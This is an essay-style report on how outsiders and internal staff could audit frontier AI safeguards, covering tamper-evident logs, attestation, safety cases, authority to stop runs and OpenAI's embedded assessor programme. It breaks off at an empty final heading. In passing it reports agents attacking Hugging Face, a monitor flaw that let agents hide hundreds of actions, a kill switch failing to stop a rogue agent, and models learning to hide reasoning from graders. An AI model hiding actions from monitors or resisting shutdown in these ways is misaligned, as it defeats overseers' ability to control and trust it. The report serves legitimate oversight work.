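To check an entry later, the auditor hashes it and combines the result with the neighbouring hash from each of the 30 rounds in turn. If the final result matches the root, the entry was in the log in exactly that form. The company supplies only 30 hashes, which take up less than a kilobyte in a common format. A similar proof shows that today's log contains yesterday's log unchanged. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) recommends such a log so that people can detect later changes to the records of how an AI system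 assessed a grant application.

The company has to send the root to someone outside quickly, because until then it could rewrite the log and compute a new root. Even if it sends a root every hour, it can still change entries made since the last one. A dishonest company could also keep two logs and show one to the auditor and the other to a regulator, which Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues (2026) call a "split view" in *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI*. It could also present an old version of the log that lacks recent entries, which they call a "rollback".

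Independent witnesses can prevent both. A witness is an outside organisation that signs each new root only after checking that the new log extends the last one it signed. If auditors accept only recent roots signed by several witnesses, the company would need the witnesses' help to show different people different histories. An insurer and a university could act as witnesses without reading the log, because they would check only hashes, which don't reveal its contents. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) describes a prototype that issues durable receipts for an AI system's policy decisions but has no protocol for witnesses.

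### Missing and false entries

A tamper-evident log can still be incomplete. If a request bypasses the logging system, the log has no record of it, and checking the hashes won't reveal that it is missing.

Auditors can look for gaps in the logs by creating events themselves. If a system fails to log 1% of requests at random, an auditor who sends 300 requests through ordinary accounts and then asks for the log entries has a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. This test doesn't cover the company's internal agents, so the auditor has to repeat it on every route that requests can take. Auditors can also compare totals from separate systems. If the billing system charged for a million answers and the log contains 990,000 classifier verdicts, the company has to explain the difference.

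Another solution is to block an action until it has been logged. Shiina and colleagues built a prototype called CORDE for AI agents that handle private data. Before any of a user's data leaves the protected system, the agent must record exactly what it is sending, to whom and why. It can send the data only after a separate logging service confirms the entry, so the data stays inside if the service doesn't respond. The user can later read the entries and check that they came from the same log that the agent uses.

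The log entries added 0.44% to the time each task took on a benchmark in which agents make frequent calls to outside services, with the model running on an Nvidia H100 chip. That figure compares the same workflow with and without the log entries, so it doesn't measure the full overhead of running an AI service on secure hardware. Shiina and colleagues also assume that the company won't do anything users could detect, and leave out leaks through side channels such as timing. But the principle would suit the gate around a model, which could hold back each answer until the log contains the classifier's verdict.

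False entries are harder to detect. If an engineer records two approvals when only one person approved a change, the log will preserve the false entry like any other. Auditors need a second record from a system that the engineer doesn't control, such as the approver's login history. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) proposes linking each decision about an agent to what the network, identity, device and data controls then did. An auditor could then see, for example, that the policy engine denied a file transfer that the network allowed. Tallam has tested only the core of this design, not a full system with live agents. In those tests, each decision took a few microseconds.

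### Proving which software ran

A log entry could also falsely record that a classifier checked a request. Remote attestation addresses this by providing hardware-rooted cryptographic evidence of which software a machine is running. It uses a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a computer that shields the code and data inside it from the rest of the machine.

Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, built a prototype that lets users check whether a safeguard ran before an agent replied. It works as follows:

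1. The developer loads a program containing the safeguard into the TEE, which computes the program's hash.
2. The program runs the agent, applies the safeguard, and hashes the user's request and the reply.
3. The TEE signs a statement that contains both hashes.
4. The user checks the signature, compares the program's hash with that of the published code, and confirms that the second hash matches the request and reply.

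The agent can stay secret because only the program around it has to be public. Jin and colleagues simulated cheating by changing the safeguard's code 10 times, the signed statement 100 times and the reply 100 times, and the checks caught every change.

The prototype ran on Amazon's cloud. The safeguards and replies took 25% to 38% longer than on an ordinary server, and each signed statement added about a tenth of a second. The server cost $0.192 an hour instead of $0.0104, more than 18 times as much, mainly because the secure environment needs far more memory. A large developer already pays for powerful servers, so its relative cost could be quite different.

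The same experiment shows how little attestation reveals about a safeguard's quality. Llama Guard 3, one of the safeguards tested, caught only 54% of the unsafe content, and the prototype could still produce a valid proof for each miss. Llama Guard also ran on an outside service, so the hash covered the program that called the classifier but not the classifier itself. Auditors should therefore check which parts of a system an attestation covers. Jin and colleagues warn developers not to advertise the result as proof of safety, since a malicious developer could also study the public safeguard and find ways around it.

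*KNOX* (2026) carefully distinguishes between running a check and getting it right. In its design, the hardware signs a statement that the system checked an agent's proposed action against every applicable rule before the action took effect. Where a rule needs interpretation, the statement identifies the judge, what the judge saw and what it answered. Testing is still needed to establish whether the answer was correct.

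Attestation can help with the GPT-5.5 problem by showing whether the live system matches the one that was tested. Before testing, the developer could give the auditor hashes of the model, the classifiers, their thresholds and the routing rules. The test servers and the live servers would then attest to what they were running, and any difference would show up immediately. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a prototype for part of this. The prototype runs safety benchmarks on Llama 3.1 inside secure hardware and publishes the results in a registry, where users can check that they are using the model that passed.

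*IMMACULATE* (2026) relies on random checks instead. The provider publishes a hash of its model and sends a commitment to the model's intermediate calculations with each answer. An auditor can later pick answers at random and check whether they came from that model. To cover safeguards, the scheme would also have to include the classifiers and the routing, because replacing either can weaken protection without changing the model.

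None of these comparisons would have caught Volkswagen's emissions cheating, because the cars ran the same software in the laboratory and on the road, so the hashes would have matched. An auditor has to read the code for rules that treat testers differently and also test the live system through accounts that the company can't identify.

### Read-only feeds

Between visits, an auditor could follow a safeguard through a monitoring feed. Every few minutes, the feed might report the hash of the classifier in use, the number of requests and verdicts, and the age of the oldest unanswered alert. If there were fewer verdicts than requests, the auditor would know within the hour that some traffic was going unchecked.

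The feed must not give outsiders a way into the company's systems. Brundage and colleagues suggest a data diode, a device that would let the company send information to the auditor but wouldn't let the auditor send commands back. The two would agree in advance on the few facts it sends. But the diode protects the company more than the auditor, because it passes on whatever data the company's sensors produce. This is why AAL-3 still depends on trusting the monitoring equipment, and why AAL-4 would add checks on the hardware.

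### When a finding stops being valid

A feed is most useful if everyone has agreed on which changes matter. Brundage and colleagues want each certificate to list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety configuration and how users reach the model. A material change would flag or downgrade the certificate until someone reviews it. They acknowledge that nobody has settled what counts as material.

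A developer and its auditor could start with rules like these:

| Change | Findings that lapse | What restores them |
|---|---|---|
| A new model, or further training of the old one | How well the safeguards as a whole resist attack; how well monitors detect the model's misbehaviour | New red-team tests and incident replays |
| A retrained classifier or a looser threshold | The classifier's miss rate | The fixed test set plus a fresh sample |
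| A stricter threshold | The false-alarm rate | A test on harmless requests |
| A new tool or wider permissions for an agent | Whether staff can stop the agent before it does harm | A new hazard analysis and a shutdown drill |
| A new route to the model, or changed routing | Coverage | A configuration check on every route |
| A change in who can edit rules or sign updates | Who controls the safeguards | A review of permissions and recent changes |
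| A new public jailbreak that works | Resistance to attack | A fix and a retest |

In this scheme, retraining a classifier wouldn't invalidate the finding that two people approve every change, so the auditor would only have to repeat part of the work. That avoids the revalidation problem that FIPS 140-3 creates for urgent patches. The last row is there because a finding can become outdated even if the company changes nothing.

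Small changes also need a limit, because a developer could lower a threshold slightly every week without any single step triggering a review. The auditor should compare the live configuration with the one from the last full test, as well as with last week's. An expiry date is a useful fallback for changes that nobody thought to list. Brundage and colleagues suggest reviewing slow-moving matters such as governance every year or half-year, holding reviews after events such as releases and incidents, and monitoring configurations automatically.

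### The auditor as a security risk

Companies can reasonably object that an auditor with this much access is itself a danger. Charnock and colleagues describe how an evaluator could analyse token probabilities to work out details of a model's design, or use a version without safety training to plan a cyber attack. They add that someone who works for several developers might unintentionally carry one company's methods to another.

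For safeguards, the most sensitive material is probably the list of attacks that still work. An auditing firm that kept such lists for several developers would be an obvious target, and a thief could use the attacks immediately. Access rules should therefore keep these lists on the developer's machines and give auditors only the access they need, which rarely includes a copy of the model's weights and never includes permission to change the live rules.

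Other industries have dealt with similar risks. When one company considers buying another, a "clean team" may study confidential files in a "clean room", apart from people who could misuse the information. Charnock and colleagues also list protections such as escorts, background checks, records of every file opened, and accounts that expire automatically. They conclude that such measures can probably reduce the risks enough to justify more access.

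Each protection takes something away from the audit, however:

- On-site rooms keep secrets inside the company, but they also make it easier for the company to watch the auditor prepare. Brundage and colleagues say secure test environments should prevent the company from observing or influencing the tests. The auditor could bring sealed test cases and reveal them only after the configuration is fixed.
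- Restricted teams limit leaks, but their colleagues can't check the evidence. At least two people from the auditing firm should see each sensitive item, so that no important finding depends on one person's memory.
- Redaction suits published reports better than evidence. If the company blacks out a file before the auditor sees it, the auditor can't tell whether it has hidden a trade secret or a failure. It would be better to let someone on the team read the original and agree to the redactions afterwards.

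Secure hardware could eventually reduce these compromises by letting an auditor run tests on a model that neither side can copy, using test questions that the developer can't read. Anthropic and AISI have tried this with a tool called PySyft on Nvidia H100 chips, but only on small systems that weren't in commercial use. Charnock and colleagues add that these tools still require everyone involved to be online at the same time.

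Companies will still refuse some requests for access. Brundage and colleagues propose quick mediation for disputes, and say that an auditor should draw a negative conclusion when a company refuses without a good reason, as financial auditors do. For example, if a company won't show its alert records, the auditor shouldn't report that staff respond to alerts on time.

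## Responsibilities inside the company

Unlike outside auditors, who visit for a limited time, a developer's own staff can examine its safeguards all year. They also already have much of the access that outsiders struggle to get. Banks and other large companies often organise this work according to the three-lines model, and the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) published the current version in 2020. Operating teams run an activity and manage its risks from day to day. A risk function, staffed by specialists in safety, security or compliance, advises those teams and challenges their decisions. Internal audit examines both groups and reports to the board, so the managers it criticises can't easily bury its findings.

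### Three lines for one monitor

For a monitor that watches internal AI agents, the tasks might divide like this:

| Line | Who | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Operating teams | Engineers who run the monitor; researchers whose agents it watches | Connect every run to the monitor, answer alerts, pause agents, record outages |
| Risk function | Safety and security specialists outside the research teams | Set limits on blind time and missed alerts, plant test cases, approve or refuse looser settings |
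| Internal audit | A chief audit executive and staff who report to a board committee | Trace a sample of alerts to their outcome, look for runs the monitor never covered, check that the risk function does its job, tell the board about overdue repairs |

Suppose a research team asks for a higher alert threshold because it gets too many false alarms. The engineers prepare the change. The risk function replays past incidents at the new threshold, counts how many more the system would miss, and approves or rejects the change. Six months later, internal audit checks whether the risk function ran the replay or approved the change without it.

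The model has a mixed record. In 2013 a British parliamentary commission on banking concluded that the model had given banks a misplaced sense of security. Responsibilities had become blurred, and staff in risk, compliance and audit lacked the status to challenge front-line colleagues.

AI developers could repeat that mistake, since their risk functions are young and change often. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reports that in April 2025 OpenAI put all its safety governance under its Safety Advisory Group, a committee whose leaders serve one-year terms. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had dissolved its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) reports that OpenAI denied this and said its research leads for cyber, biological and chemical, and self-improvement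 risks all report to the head of safety. An auditor would care less about the team's name than about whether those leads can refuse a research manager's request without being overruled.

### Setting up internal audit

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* reports little evidence, as of December 2025, that anyone provided assurance about frontier developers' organisational controls or their compliance with their own safety frameworks. A developer that wants internal audit has to decide who does the audits, how often, and what the auditors may access.

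Internal auditors know the systems, can follow a repair over several months, and work within the company's existing security. But outsiders may not trust a company that audits itself, and auditors recruited from the safety teams need a waiting period before they examine anything they helped to build. An outside firm has established methods and looks more independent, but it may sell the company other services, and the company must either share sensitive material with the firm or withhold it.

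The paper favours keeping a chief audit executive on staff to plan the audits and bring in specialists when needed. The most sensitive files can stay with that executive while the specialists work from written answers. This seems the best arrangement for auditing a monitor of AI agents, although specialists who see only written answers must rely on the company for the facts. A company can change its arrangement later. Monzo, a British bank, moved from a fully outsourced audit function to a mixed one and then to a largely in-house one between 2018 and 2024.

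In most industries, internal auditors review high-risk areas about once a year. Major AI models appear roughly every 110 days, so a yearly audit would catch only one release in three or four. Full audits every quarter would take a lot of time from the engineers who run the safeguards. A schedule that varies by task makes more sense. Software could check continuously that the monitor covers every run, auditors could sample the monitor's alerts each quarter, and once a year they could review who has authority to stop a run. After an incident, a "rapid assurance" review takes six to eight weeks and supports only limited conclusions. The auditing software also needs to be checked, because it can fail as silently as the monitor.

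Deciding how much information to give auditors is the hardest choice. Organisation charts and procedures show what the company intends, interviews and incident records show what staff do, and logs and configurations show what the machines did. The more useful the evidence, the more it would help an attacker, who could use incident records to learn which alerts staff tend to ignore and the configuration to learn how to avoid triggering one.

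The paper suggests clean rooms, tiered access and monitored, time-limited sessions. OpenAI used such limits when it let Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, read the internal reasoning of its o3 and o4-mini models. If the company can't allow even that, the auditors should offer only limited assurance and explain how the missing evidence affects their conclusions.

### A safety case for a misuse safeguard

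Auditors also need specific claims to test, and a safety case can supply them. Anthropic wrote in its safety case sketches that a case should be a "clear and checkable argument", ideally for an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) takes "safe enough" to mean that a system poses no unacceptable risk, so someone must still decide what risk is acceptable.

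In a small invented case for the classifier on a public model, the company expects 200 serious attempts a year to get help with a biological weapon. The top claim is that no more than ten a year will get past the safeguards.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | How an auditor could test it |
|---|---|---|
| Every request passes through the classifier | Configuration checks; matching counts of requests and verdicts | Send requests from anonymous accounts and look for them in the log |
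| Finding a jailbreak takes an expert at least 40 hours | Red-team reports that state the testers' access and time | Hire a new team and confirm that it attacks the live version |
| At most 2% of attackers would persist until they found one | Records of banned accounts; threat research | Question the data and recalculate with a higher figure |
| The company closes any public jailbreak within three days | Dates of past reports and fixes | Time every case in the period, including those the company rated minor |

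If all four hold and attackers work alone, four attempts a year succeed. The 2% figure is little more than a guess. At 10%, twenty attempts would succeed and the top claim would fail.

The assumption most likely to fail is that attackers work alone. Once someone publishes a jailbreak, others can use it without skill or patience. At 200 attempts a year, or about 0.55 a day, a public jailbreak that works for three days lets through about 1.6 more attempts, which keeps the total under six. One that works for 60 days lets through about 33 more, and the claim fails by a wide margin. The claim holds only if the company fixes a single public jailbreak within about 11 days, or sooner if publication attracts more attackers. An auditor with limited time should therefore focus on how quickly the company fixes jailbreaks, even though the 40 hours of expert effort is the more striking figure.

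The same approach can work for misbehaviour by the model. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo Research will assess four claims about OpenAI's models: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not elicit it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. A single logged attempt would disprove the claim about internal use. The claim about strong tests is harder to judge because it depends on how hard the testers tried.

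Companies can also break their own training rules by accident. Developers want to keep a model's written reasoning away from the automated graders that score it, since a model rewarded for innocent-looking reasoning may learn to hide what it is doing. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* says that OpenAI nevertheless exposed this reasoning to graders during some of the training of its recent models, and that Anthropic had made the same mistake. A safety case that relies on such a rule should include the grader settings from every training run as evidence, because the written rule shows only what the company intended.

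### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

Most safety cases concern the release of a system, but an agent can also do harm during training. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

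The technical proposals cover alignment, containment and monitoring. Developers would check training data for tasks that reward cheating, track whether models recognise tests, and set thresholds that block further progress. They would also have versions of the model still in training attack the sandbox that contains it, and store records of agents' actions where nobody can rewrite them. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines don't cover internal or external deployment.

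OpenAI has proposed that several senior managers review the safety case for each training run and that any one of them be able to veto the run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report. The managers in charge of the run would answer for the safety case and for the response to any incident, including in their performance reviews. Developers would also track where a model's output goes, such as into another model's training data, so that they could undo the effects if the first model proved misaligned. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the processes the company had introduced.

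Individual vetoes improve on a committee vote because one worried manager can stop a run. But the people OpenAI names all work for the same chief executive and face the same release dates. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi would also give vetoes to the board and members of the technical staff, and would count an attempted breach as an incident even when a safeguard stops it. Counting failed attempts seems right for auditors too, since otherwise a month in which every attempt happened to fail would look the same as a month with no attempts.

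Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in 2011 that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that supports that conclusion, a tendency called confirmation bias. The British military aircraft Nimrod XV230 had a safety case when it caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The official review found that the people who prepared the case had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe, and had missed the danger that destroyed it.

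OpenAI's list includes a partial remedy, the pre-mortem, in which staff imagine that the run has gone wrong and explain why. A stronger remedy would be to pay a separate team to write the case against the run, then give both documents to the people who can veto it.

AI safety cases also rest on immature science. AISI warned against expecting high confidence from the safety-case sketches of 2024, and said that most of the crucial details would depend on scientific debate about experiments. This limits what an auditor can conclude about the top claim, but building a safety case can still be useful. A contributor to *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases* describes a danger he thinks few people are working on, in which one misaligned copy of a model persuades all the others. He says he is considering it only because he has been thinking about how to build a comprehensive safety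 case.

### Who may weaken a safeguard, and who may stop a run

Besides deciding who can veto a run at the start, the company needs to decide who can loosen the safeguards once it is under way. An exception should need two approvers, one of them from the risk function and neither of them the researcher who wants it. Emergencies need a faster procedure. American nuclear plants may depart from their licence conditions when public safety urgently requires it, but a licensed senior operator must approve the departure first. If the departure breaks the plant's technical specifications, the plant must tell the regulator within an hour.

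An AI developer could do much the same with a short exception record, which would state:

- which safeguard and which runs the exception affects, and why;
- who asked for it and who approved it;
- what protects the runs in the meantime;
- when the safeguard will switch itself back on.

The risk function would review each recorded exception the next day, and internal audit would count the exceptions every quarter. If the same exception keeps recurring, the company has in effect changed the rule without acknowledging it.

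One person should be able to stop a run, but that person may not respond. OpenAI's 30-minute pause rule depends on staff acting, while the company's September proposal adds an automatic pause if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. That pause would not trigger if an engineer acknowledged the alert and then did nothing. It would be safer to pause the run unless somebody records a reason to continue.

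In November, OpenAI said it could stop a model's output in research workloads within 35 seconds of an instruction, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). People have half an hour to decide, about 50 times as long, so stopping the output faster would save little time. The mechanism still has to work, though, and Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports that David Robinson, who left OpenAI in 2026, cited an incident in which a "kill switch" failed to stop a rogue agent.

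A company should make it harder to restart a model than to stop one. In July, OpenAI paused internal access to a long-running model after failures it had not anticipated in its tests. It built new evaluations and monitoring before restoring limited access. An auditor should ask for the evidence behind each restart, because the pressure to catch up is strongest then.

### What the developers' frameworks say

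OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each specify who makes such decisions in a published framework. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires models with "High" capability to have sufficient safeguards before deployment, and models with "Critical" capability to have them during development as well. The Safety Advisory Group evaluates models and reports to the company's leadership and to the board's Safety and Security Committee. In its November 2026 account, OpenAI says a model needs a safety review to advance from research to internal use and from there to release. But it says the advisory group and the board committee "may" review or oversee these decisions, so an auditor would have to ask when their review or oversight is required.

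A separate document, the Frontier Governance Framework, explains how OpenAI meets its legal duties. OpenAI applies it to deployed models, and to internal models only in some cases, where the risk comes from a model getting around oversight. OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework includes internal practices that go beyond the law. Auditors should test compliance with both documents, because a company could meet its legal duties while neglecting its other promises.

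At Anthropic, high-risk cases went to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that chooses some of the directors, according to *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025). Under Google DeepMind's vaguer plan, "appropriate" bodies would approve the response when a model reached an alert threshold. The plan named three councils joined by "and/or", so an auditor couldn't tell which council's approval was required.

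Companies' commitments to halt development and deployment have also changed. An early edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that all three policies it compared set conditions for halting both. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause for lack of adequate safeguards unless it had a significant lead over competitors. A safety auditor has little basis for checking whether Anthropic has such a lead, because that is a commercial judgement. Boards may become more involved, since the voluntary accord that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026 provides for a board committee.

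### Staff who raise concerns

Warnings need to reach the people with formal authority to act on them. *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026), a New York Times investigation, reports that two employees emailed top executives months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, worried that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible to keep the release on schedule, and the employees say the company added no security measures.

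California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, prohibits retaliation against employees who work on the most serious safety risks and who report a substantial danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or colleagues with the power to act. Large developers must offer an anonymous internal reporting channel, give monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and pass the reports to officers and directors every quarter.

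Outside auditors are not on the law's list of protected recipients, a serious gap that puts staff at risk. According to Mediafax's *Cercetători concediați de OpenAI denunță riscurile legate de inteligența artificială*, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers whom it accused of improperly passing sensitive information to recipients including an outside review group. The researchers say they acted within their duties. A developer could reduce the uncertainty by stating in the audit contract which auditors its staff may speak to, about what, and whose permission they do not need.

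Staff who are protected from dismissal for raising concerns may still get no answer. Internal audit could review every concern staff raised during the year, including those sent by ordinary email, and check who replied, what evidence they gave and what changed. If executives reject a warning about monitoring because of a release date, the board committee should see the warning and the reply before the release.

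## Who carries out the audits

An outside organisation needs people who can break a classifier and people who can trace approvals through a year of records to audit AI safeguards well. It also needs enough independence to publish an unwelcome result. The table compares five kinds of candidate, and its last column shows whether each has the power to demand access when a developer refuses it.

| Candidate | Skill | Access | Independence | Capacity | Legal power |
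|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government institutes | Attacking safeguards; knowledge of national security threats | Early models and some non-public tools | No income from developers, but open to political pressure | AISI has the largest published record of safeguard tests | None under voluntary agreements |
| Non-profit evaluators | Studying how models misbehave; attacking monitors | Internal code and documents in a few pilots | Donors pay, but staff often know people at the developers | A few dozen people at METR | None |
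| Commercial evaluators | Red-teaming; studying the inside of models | The client decides | Developers usually pay | Can raise capital from investors | None |
| Consultancies and accounting firms | Checking records and controls | Anthropic has promised Accenture access like an employee's | Often have other business with developers | Very large workforces, probably with few safeguard specialists | None over safeguards |
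| Certification bodies | Functional safety and management systems | Documents, interviews and site visits | The applicant pays | Many trained auditors, probably few who know AI | Can only withhold a certificate |

### Government institutes and non-profits

Government institutes are good at breaking safeguards, but they depend on developers' cooperation. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's agreements with both institutes as voluntary. A developer can therefore limit testers' time, and an institute that publishes a harsh report may get less access next time. The European AI Office supervises developers under EU law but gets some of its expertise from outside. METR has a contract to advise the office on assessing the risk that people lose control of AI systems.

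METR has more money than it can easily turn into staff. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. On 24 November its website named 25 technical and seven operations staff, besides its leaders and policy staff. That isn't much larger than the 30-person organisation in The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, an article from April. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, has said that it is struggling to hire enough researchers, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*

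Six people from Apollo Research will work on one embedded assessment at OpenAI. If METR assigned six people to each developer, its 25 technical staff could cover four developers, with one person left over.

METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies, and it refuses donations from employees of frontier developers, but it uses large amounts of free computing credit from the companies it evaluates. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have a conflict of interest.

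Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it gave METR. The point about authority seems the most serious, and it applies to every private evaluator. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 12 evaluations that METR did with developers and three that it did without any company's involvement. Those three covered Chinese models that anyone could download. The public can't download the monitors and logs around a closed model, so a private auditor can't examine them unless the developer agrees.

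### Commercial firms

Commercial evaluators can attract investors because developers pay for their work. LMArena (2026), which ranks models by users' preferences, raised $150 million in January, about twice METR's $71 million. It sells evaluations to AI developers and other businesses, and by December 2025 its annualized sales had passed $30 million. But LMArena measures how useful people find a model's answers, so its growth adds little capacity for safeguard audits. The private firms that attacked GPT-6 Astra for OpenAI have more relevant skills, although a firm that wants repeat business has a reason to avoid findings that embarrass its client.

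Accounting firms already know how to test operating effectiveness. They often produce SOC 2 Type 2 reports on how well cloud companies' security controls worked over several months. Such a firm could check OpenAI's alert records against the company's 30-minute pause rule, but it would probably need outside specialists to judge whether the monitor had raised the right alerts.

Certification bodies such as the German TÜVs could assess a signing module or a shutdown switch against existing standards. They could do less to assess classifiers, because no standard yet sets a pass mark for them.

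### The pledge and the summer pilot

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. The evaluators would verify that Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine its training processes as well as finished models. Amodei cited banking as a precedent, where supervisors sometimes work inside banks alongside employees. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise the same day. An evaluator who works inside a developer this way is an embedded assessor.

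OpenAI had already tried a small version from 21 July to 11 August, when the AI safety non-profits METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. According to *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, the researchers could read internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI accompanied them on site and lent them devices that stayed in the building.

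They found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitor. OpenAI said it had patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood hadn't verified the fixes.

OpenAI received a 61-page report on the summer pilot, while the public got only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose what it had removed. METR had better terms for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the risks from agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR told readers there that, except where it noted otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Readers of the pilot's summary have no comparable assurance. Both evaluators said they expected future work to be more transparent.

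### OpenAI's first phase

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors. The table draws on OpenAI's terms as thezvi quotes them and on ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

| Assessor | Question | Access | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Could models covertly work against OpenAI's intentions, and would its safeguards notice? | Selected models, including unreleased ones; training data; monitoring systems; flagged behaviour | Agreed claims, models and periods only |
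| METR | How did models misbehave in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and what did tests and monitors miss? | Saved versions of the model; records of its actions; monitoring records | One training run |
| Transluce | What do OpenAI's own alignment tests miss? | Models, safety documents and researchers | OpenAI approves all three in advance |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training? | OpenAI's internal models and systems, for analysis with Goodfire's own software | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

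METR has unusual freedom within its one run because it can set its own priorities and change its experiments as it learns more. OpenAI has preliminarily agreed to a second METR assessment, which would test a monitor. But OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the work would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed in October, according to Mother Jones, a magazine whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright.

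Apollo has published the most detailed terms. Its six assessors will work inside OpenAI for four months and write two reports, one on training incentives and one on testing, internal use and detection. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch story, adds that Apollo gave no start date. Even if the assessors started on the day of the announcement, they would not finish until mid-March 2027.

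OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may interview, although Apollo can suggest candidates. OpenAI may also withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, creates a security risk or exposes intellectual property. It has agreed not to withhold data merely because the data is unfavourable.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was down for a weekend. Apollo can't publish this on the engineer's word. It has to confirm the outage independently or get OpenAI to attest to it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. This is better than silence, but readers still wouldn't learn about the outage.

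The redaction rules are similar. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It must also list the questions it couldn't assess, which would help readers see whether OpenAI's limits on access left part of a claim untested.

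None of these accounts mentions a cooling-off period, during which assessors may not take a job with the developer or one of its rivals after an assessment. AI companies worry that evaluators' staff could carry secrets to competitors, and an assessor who hopes to join OpenAI may write a more favorable report. A developer can also try to buy a whole firm. According to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. thezvi thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work.

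### The dispute over access

Critics compared these terms with Altman's promise of "employee-like access". NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale. She said that the assessors' access was very narrow, that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She argued that interviews help outsiders find out what they have missed. Slack messages would be especially useful in a safeguard audit, because engineers may well complain there about a faulty monitor months before anyone writes a formal report.

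The rule about unlisted employees is the most troubling. If one of them approaches Apollo's team, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI would therefore learn of the contact before an engineer could report, for example, that a manager had switched off a monitor. OpenAI has an interest in preventing leaks, but the rule removes a possible way for employees to report concerns confidentially to an outsider.

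OpenAI replied that no standards exist for embedded evaluations, and that it expects to deepen these relationships and help establish good practice. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list and have a way to get official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models.

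Standards are indeed lacking, as Anthropic also said in September. But Altman had already set one when he promised access like an employee's. METR had similarly written in October that independent experiments would ideally be run with the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying the same questions would have. thezvi welcomes the programme and its choice of assessors but thinks it falls short of Altman's pledge. He notes that OpenAI linked the programme to September's voluntary White House Accord without mentioning the pledge.

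Security is a better argument for limits on access, since attackers also target evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed that in March someone stole one of its access keys for public models and used a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers probed its public systems and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive in either incident, but it treated both as near-misses and increased its spending on security. Even if OpenAI's data stays on OpenAI's own devices, as in the summer pilot, assessors could read relevant chat channels under supervision.

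### Three dismissals at OpenAI

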